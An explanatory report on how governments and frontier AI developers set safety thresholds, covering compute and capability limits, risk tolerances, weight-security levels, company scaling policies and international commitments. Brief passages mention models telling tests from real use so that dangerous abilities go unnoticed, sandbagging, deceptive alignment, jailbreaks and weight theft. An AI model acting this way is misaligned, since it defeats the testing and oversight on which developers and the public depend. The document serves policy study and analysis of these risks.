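# How governments and frontier AI developers set safety targets as models grow more capable

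## What a safety target is and how one is measured

A safety target is any stated limit, standard or duty by which an AI developer or a government judges whether a model is safe enough. Most targets apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer scientific questions and produce images, and its developer cannot list in advance everything users will do with it. The targets cover the largest harms that might follow: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, and AI systems that act outside human control.

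Developers make these models more capable by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute"), gathering more data and improving their methods. In training, a computer runs through text or other data in small units called tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Under regularities known as scaling laws, prediction error falls as compute grows, and lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. More of the recent gains have come after the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a finished model uses extra compute on intermediate steps before it answers.

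### Why the target comes before the model

By the time a model exists, its developer has paid for it and wants to release it, which makes it a bad time to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) lists protection against such motivated reasoning among the benefits of setting limits early. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that defences against weapons-related and advanced cyber misuse may need significant resources and lead time. A developer that waits until the model is finished may not have these defences ready.

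Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave the public exposed if it waits for conclusive data.

The if-then commitment is an attempt to get around this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires safeguards once those models arrive and little more than some testing before then. The commitment depends on being able to tell when a model has capability X.

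### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the file of learned parameters). The commitment needs both conditions because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not even store the model.

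The ideal test would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes more practical substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that involve a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, note where novices need the most help, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. They can also quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the most common method in 2024.

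A quiz is easier than the task it stands for, so a model that fails is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, while one that passes may be dangerous or may only be good at quizzes. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold. To find a model's best performance, testers have to try different prompts and extra tools, which may reveal an ability that the first attempt missed. They also have to rule out answers memorised from training data. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

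Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not measure how many people want to misuse it or how well society could withstand that misuse. The wording of thresholds is also a weakness. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) collects complaints that developers define their thresholds loosely, and cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI's first framework, which reasonable observers could read differently. In 2023, the British government advised writing thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

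### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which rules apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For many large language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction.

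Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules have used.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula. They also accept a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed actually used. One worked example assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the model above needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks.

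The European Commission allows a developer's compute estimate to be off by 30 percent either way. A model at 3.6 × 10²⁵ would be above the threshold even with that error, but a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ could also be above it. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a process called distillation, it need not count the compute that went into the parent.

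Distillation is one of several reasons why compute is a poor proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways to get comparable capability while staying under a legal threshold. Another reason is that models can be improved after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the original run's compute when they wrote. On those figures, the model in the example could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations or more, while its official count would barely change. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the count has since become harder to interpret because reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the compute spent on running a model have both grown in importance.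 The regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) all attached their duties to training compute, so the compute spent on running a model does not count under any of them.

Lawmakers use training compute anyway, mostly because it can be measured early and verified. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms. No other available measure has all of these properties. Statistics on how people use a model may track risk better, but they exist only after release.

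Heim and Koessler conclude that a training compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches much the same view, with the proviso "if training compute thresholds are used at all". The researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a clear lack of consensus in the literature. The argument for a first filter seems the stronger one as long as frontier capability still requires very large training runs, but it weakens with every technique that improves capability in ways training compute doesn't measure.

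### Risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most harm, stated by severity and probability, that a developer or government will accept. Other industries have had numerical risk tolerances for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

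Severity and probability have to stay separate. Suppose one model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Multiplication gives the same answer for both:

- 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year
- 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

A limit on expected deaths would treat these models the same, though a government might well fear the larger disaster more, since it could overwhelm hospitals or public order. The government can reflect that concern with a tolerance made of several pairs of values, each setting a maximum probability for a given number of deaths. Suppose the rule permits accidents with 100 deaths at up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and accidents with 1,000 deaths at only 1 in 100,000. The model with the smaller accident just passes, while the one with the larger accident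 has ten times the permitted probability. Safety engineers draw such rules as a line on a chart of frequency against fatalities. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators use several pairs much more often than one, at least for deaths.

Risk tolerances are the only targets that address harm directly, but they are also the ones developers are least able to apply. Aviation has records of past failures and a good understanding of how parts break, while a frontier model may fail or help an attacker in unprecedented ways. A strict numerical limit would also give a developer a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk tolerances to inform decisions, but not determine them, until the estimates improve. The tolerances would mainly help to set capability thresholds.

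### Safeguard standards

A safeguard standard sets how strong a protection must be. The best-known example, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, covers the theft of model weights. It lists 38 ways to steal them, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. RAND interviewed about 30 experts for the report.

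| Level | Attacks the system can likely stop | Some measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four independent layers |
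| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Because each level is defined by an adversary, a developer can match the levels to capability thresholds, protecting more dangerous models against stronger thieves. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

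A high security level does not protect against a customer who misuses the model through its ordinary interface. It also does not cover know-how, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a parallel set of five levels for protecting know-how.

### Procedural duties

A procedural duty obliges a developer to take a step, such as running a test, publishing a document or telling an authority. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a model above the compute threshold to notify the European Commission. The Commission expected notice within two weeks for models that developers had already trained, were training or were planning when the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies also write such duties for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules on the timing, publication and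 outside review of its risk reports.

An outsider can usually check whether a notice arrived on time without any theory of how AI causes harm. But a notice can arrive on time even when the model is very dangerous. The value of a duty to notify depends on what the recipient learns from the notice and has the power to do about it.

### From capability to residual risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out a sequence in which developers combine several of these targets. Analysts begin with threat modelling, in which they pick a severe outcome, such as the release of a biological weapon, and trace the steps someone might take to cause it using a model. The steps where a model would help most guide the choice of capability threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the risk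 that remains, called residual risk, is low enough for release or further training.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose ten groups a year would try to build a certain weapon, a model's advice would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting the advice. The model then adds 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one a century. Safeguards that stop 99 groups in 100 would reduce this to one every thousand years. If there were a hundred groups instead of ten, the rate would be one a century even with these stronger safeguards.

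Experiments can help estimate two of these inputs. Trials with harmless stand-ins can help show how much the advice helps, and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its faults, can test the safeguards, though only with attacks they think of. The number of groups that would try is a guess about human intentions, which testing the model cannot improve. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most estimates of frontier risk are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

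Choosing a baseline also requires judgement. A developer can measure risk against the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to that from tools already available. A fixed baseline gives a stable standard but may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The marginal approach avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk without breaching its limit, and the total keeps growing. How much total risk is tolerable depends on values, and both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues say companies should not decide this alone.

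If-then commitments also rested on the assumption that evidence would eventually show whether a risk was high or low. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, revised his view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay of February 2026. He described a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. Anthropic had adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk of weapons assistance was low. More than nine months of further work, including a randomised trial, had not shown that it was high. Karnofsky now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to protect the public and late enough to persuade governments to act.

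## 2023 and 2024: the first company policies and government pledges

The earliest pledges of this period came on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to the White House to announce eight promises, none of which set a limit on risk. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They would also share information about risks, take reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders, mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

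A company could keep the promise to test and still release a model that did badly, because the text did not specify a test result that would stop a release. Ten months later, a larger group of companies made commitments in Seoul that affirmed nearly the same eight points as "current best practices" and added thresholds.

### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

The idea of tying a stopping rule to test results came largely from ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that adopting such a policy should be a strong signal that a developer will notice when further scaling is too dangerous, and will react. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt one, with advice from ARC Evals. Its policy took effect on 19 September 2023.

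Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. Each level paired a description of dangerous abilities with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the "containment measures" in place before it stored a model with those abilities, and the "deployment measures" in place before anyone, including its own staff, used it.

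ASL-1 was for models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that might offer some information about weapons but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It acknowledged that the biosafety analogy is weak here, because the pathogens at the top biosafety level already exist, while nobody had built an ASL-4 model.

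Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which a developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

For ASL-3, Anthropic promised enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal a model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if leading experts, after many dozens of hours on each subject, could not get seriously useful weapons help from it with its safeguards on.

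The tests had to identify a dangerous model while it was still in training. Anthropic committed to running them after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute includes improvements in training methods, so a new technique that makes a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computation counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic also wanted the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

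Suppose that real danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests are designed to trigger at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger them, and the next test would come at 36, late but still well short of 60. Even a model that only just missed the trigger would be at 40 by the next test, so training could continue by a factor of 1.5 (60/40) while the evaluators work. This arithmetic is useful only if someone can tell how far a test result is from real danger, and Anthropic described the design of such tests as a "nascent area of research".

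The most concrete test in Anthropic's policy was for autonomy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours, including writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected machines and adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected engineers could easily improve on that success rate. Passing half the tasks, in practice three of the five, would trigger the policy's response. Anthropic had not finished a test for biological weapons and was still working out with specialists which attacks to consider and how much extra risk would matter.

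If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level and the containment measures for that level were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and check whether the result was a false alarm. If it was not, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

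Anthropic could depart from its commitments in two ways. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, provided that Anthropic updated the published text before the change took effect. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic said it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in consultation with governments. The emergency exception was an early and very narrow competitor clause, a provision that ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do.

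Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy after a year. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It used the safety levels to name sets of safeguards, separate from the capability thresholds that required them. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and dropped the pause rule in 2026.

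### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. It gave each model a separate score, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. Anthropic, by contrast, assigned a whole model to one level. For weapons, a model scored medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. It scored high if someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could create a threat with its help, and critical if anyone could.

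OpenAI would score each model with and without its safeguards. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or lower to be released and high or lower to be developed further. OpenAI could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities if filters and refusals lowered its score enough. The score without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to guard the weights, since a thief could get around the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate would make the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but the leadership could act without them, and the board could reverse decisions.

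In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also noted that it relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics. The cybersecurity threshold supports his first criticism. A model reached critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help, or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI could keep developing a model that could do neither, although it had to strengthen its security once a model reached the high level.

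The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the rule on scores. It allows the release of a model that reaches the high threshold once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves more to judgement.

Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The framework named seven "Critical Capability Levels": one for autonomy and two each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One research level covered a model that could greatly speed up AI progress at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace at which algorithms improve. The other covered a model that could automate AI research entirely. OpenAI also treated fully autonomous AI research as critical, because it could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable ones.

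This framework bound its developer less tightly than the other two. Google DeepMind only aimed to have it working by early 2025. If a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add other protocols, such as a more precise test. The framework set out five security levels, roughly matched to RAND's, but the company had not decided which level each dangerous capability required. An if-then commitment requires little of a developer until the response is specified, and one forum response was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

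However, Google DeepMind was the most open about how safeguards could limit capability. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and reduce access to the technology, and that responsible development meant finding the "optimal balance". Weighing benefits against risks case by case lets a developer keep discretion that a fixed limit would remove. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of the framework in February 2025, which added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The first version had left misaligned AI for future work.

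| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rated | The whole model | The model in each of four areas | Seven separate capabilities |
| Planned test interval, by effective compute | Every 4× | Every 2× | Every 6× |
| If safeguards were not ready | Pause training | No release above medium, no further development above high | Put on hold, or add other protocols |
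| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm to or death of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" harm, with no figure |

### The argument over conditional pauses

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for an immediate six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No leading developer stopped. The scaling policies instead included if-then commitments to pause under certain conditions.

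Supporters expected such promises to win wide agreement, and the forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* argues that even people who think the risk is very small would agree to them. In *We're Not Ready*, published in October 2023, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive soon and that the world was not prepared for it. If it were up to him, the world would pause AI development at once, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, and he saw scaling policies as a good compromise with people who did not share his views. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Other supporters complained that the campaign for an immediate pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas a company could adopt a scaling policy straight away.

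Critics first objected that companies were setting their own limits. A company deciding when it may resume training is under the same commercial pressure that made it scale. Promising to pause "until" the safeguards are ready also assumes that they will be ready one day, but nobody may ever find adequate safeguards for some models.

They also objected that the policies left risk tolerance undefined, and the policies' wording supports this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI said how large a catastrophe they had in mind but did not specify what probability of one would be unacceptable. In Anthropic's policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it "substantially" increased the risk of misuse, which left unclear whether doubling a very small risk would count.

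Some critics also objected on political grounds. They thought the phrase "responsible scaling" presented continued scaling as settled and would encourage governments to leave the matter to companies. A few went further and said that safety researchers who privately believed development should already have stopped were misleading the public by promoting something much weaker.

The supporters answered that they had repeatedly called for regulation, often in the same essays. They thought it perverse to oppose an improvement because someone might mistake it for a full solution. They also denied that the policies left the burden of proof with the public, since developers would have to halt training at a warning sign until their safeguards were in place. Anthropic largely conceded the criticism about risk tolerance. It wrote of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of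 the problem, including what increase in risk was meaningful, and proposed to fill in the definitions as the science improved.

This did not satisfy the critics. They replied that the hostile reception showed scaling policies were not a compromise between the camps. They wanted conditions beyond test results, because a developer whose tests find no danger can carry on even if the tests are poor. They also asked supporters who would prefer a pause to say so at the start of what they wrote.

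Conditional promises attracted signatures, as their supporters had predicted. Within eight months of Anthropic's policy, sixteen companies had made one. But companies find it much easier to agree to conditions they will write themselves, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how strict the limits were. Stricter limits would probably have had to come from governments.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration

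Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or evading human control. A model counted even if its safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities.

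Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

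Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report their location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation reporting threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they run well below peak speed.

The reporting rule gave officials information, but it did not set a maximum risk or let them stop a release. It also rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (White House, 2025). Later American rules, including California's, also use the 10²⁶ figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a 2026 order on advanced models resemble those in the revoked one.

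Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers told the UK Parliament that, in the months before the summit, the government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the resulting declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and control dangerous capabilities.

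The declaration set no threshold and created no legally enforceable duty. Its signatories recognised the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation and accepted that national approaches might differ. Its main results were further summits, a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and closer cooperation on testing, for which Britain set up an AI Safety Institute.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in May 2024, hosts Britain and South Korea asked companies for more specific commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United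 Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It also had to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

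That last promise went further than anything in the White House commitments, and it gave companies such as Meta and Amazon, which had no published framework at the time, a rule that might require them to abandon a model. Its strength depended on where each company set its threshold. The text called for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but each company would choose its own threshold and judge whether its model had crossed it. A company could define the threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. It could therefore describe an intolerable capability without ever stating a probability of harm, so the critics' complaint about risk tolerance still applied.

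According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They had not set these thresholds by the end of the Paris summit.

The companies did better with their deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in March 2025, a month after the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before Seoul. The nine new ones came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Most of these companies might never have written one without the commitment and its deadline. METR's separate running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed no framework for six signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the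 Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

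## From 2025: models reach the thresholds and developers revise them

In 2025, the three developers with the oldest frameworks each had a model reach or come near one of their thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had a dangerous ability. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed for the first time that a model had reached its highest threshold. It decided that the model, Astra, could attack well-defended computer systems without human guidance.

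### Anthropic activates ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the less strict ASL-2. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 met the second condition, and Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3.

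One test was a small trial in which people without the relevant expertise had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Expert graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for plans made with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for those made with Opus 4, about two and a half times the control group's score. Anthropic thought the improvement with Opus 4 was too close to its level of concern to dismiss, although someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

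The new deployment safeguards covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI classifiers checked users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocked dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so it could fix them.

To protect the weights, Anthropic required two people to approve access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Such a limit works because weights are large. Copying one terabyte at one megabyte a second would take about 12 days, which would give the security team time to notice a theft.

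*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic expected a later model might. Anthropic therefore began preparing the protections early, which allowed it to release Opus 4 without a long delay. In the same month, though, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

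### OpenAI and Google DeepMind get their first warnings

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and described the extra testing and security it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a second model checked them for dangerous content. It could also ban users who tried to misuse the system.

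Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels to provide warning before a model reached them. In 2025, tests of hacking skills such as reconnaissance and tool development showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later one might, so it planned more frequent tests and brought forward its work on safeguards. That August, another version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the company took precautionary measures.

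None of these cases required a developer to abandon a model. The thresholds changed how Anthropic and OpenAI released their products, but the burden was one both companies could bear. The cases also showed that a developer can act before settling whether a model is dangerous, if its rules call for safeguards while it remains uncertain.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework a few weeks before the ASL-3 activation. The new version defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could cause such harm in a way that meets five criteria:

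- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model to the harm.
- It is measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe under the definition above.
- It is "net new", so nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- It is immediate or beyond remedy.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria, and for each it set two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

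| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new attacks from a broad goal |
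| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires strong security for a High model during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

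The Safety Advisory Group now bases its recommendation on one report about a model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. The leadership still decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The criteria removed some risks from the framework. Persuasion, one of the four original categories, no longer qualified, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication, and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in tests) became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without a fixed threshold.

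Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covered only specific, measurable risks. The objection is strong because OpenAI is least able to measure the newest dangers. The framework's fifth criterion also excludes severe harms that develop slowly and that society could in principle still repair.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but argued that it was a weak commitment because the safeguards sections contained almost nothing about the level of assurance required. Two reviewers could disagree widely about what failure rate leaves a risk "sufficiently minimized".

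### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in force as its own approach to the most serious risks.

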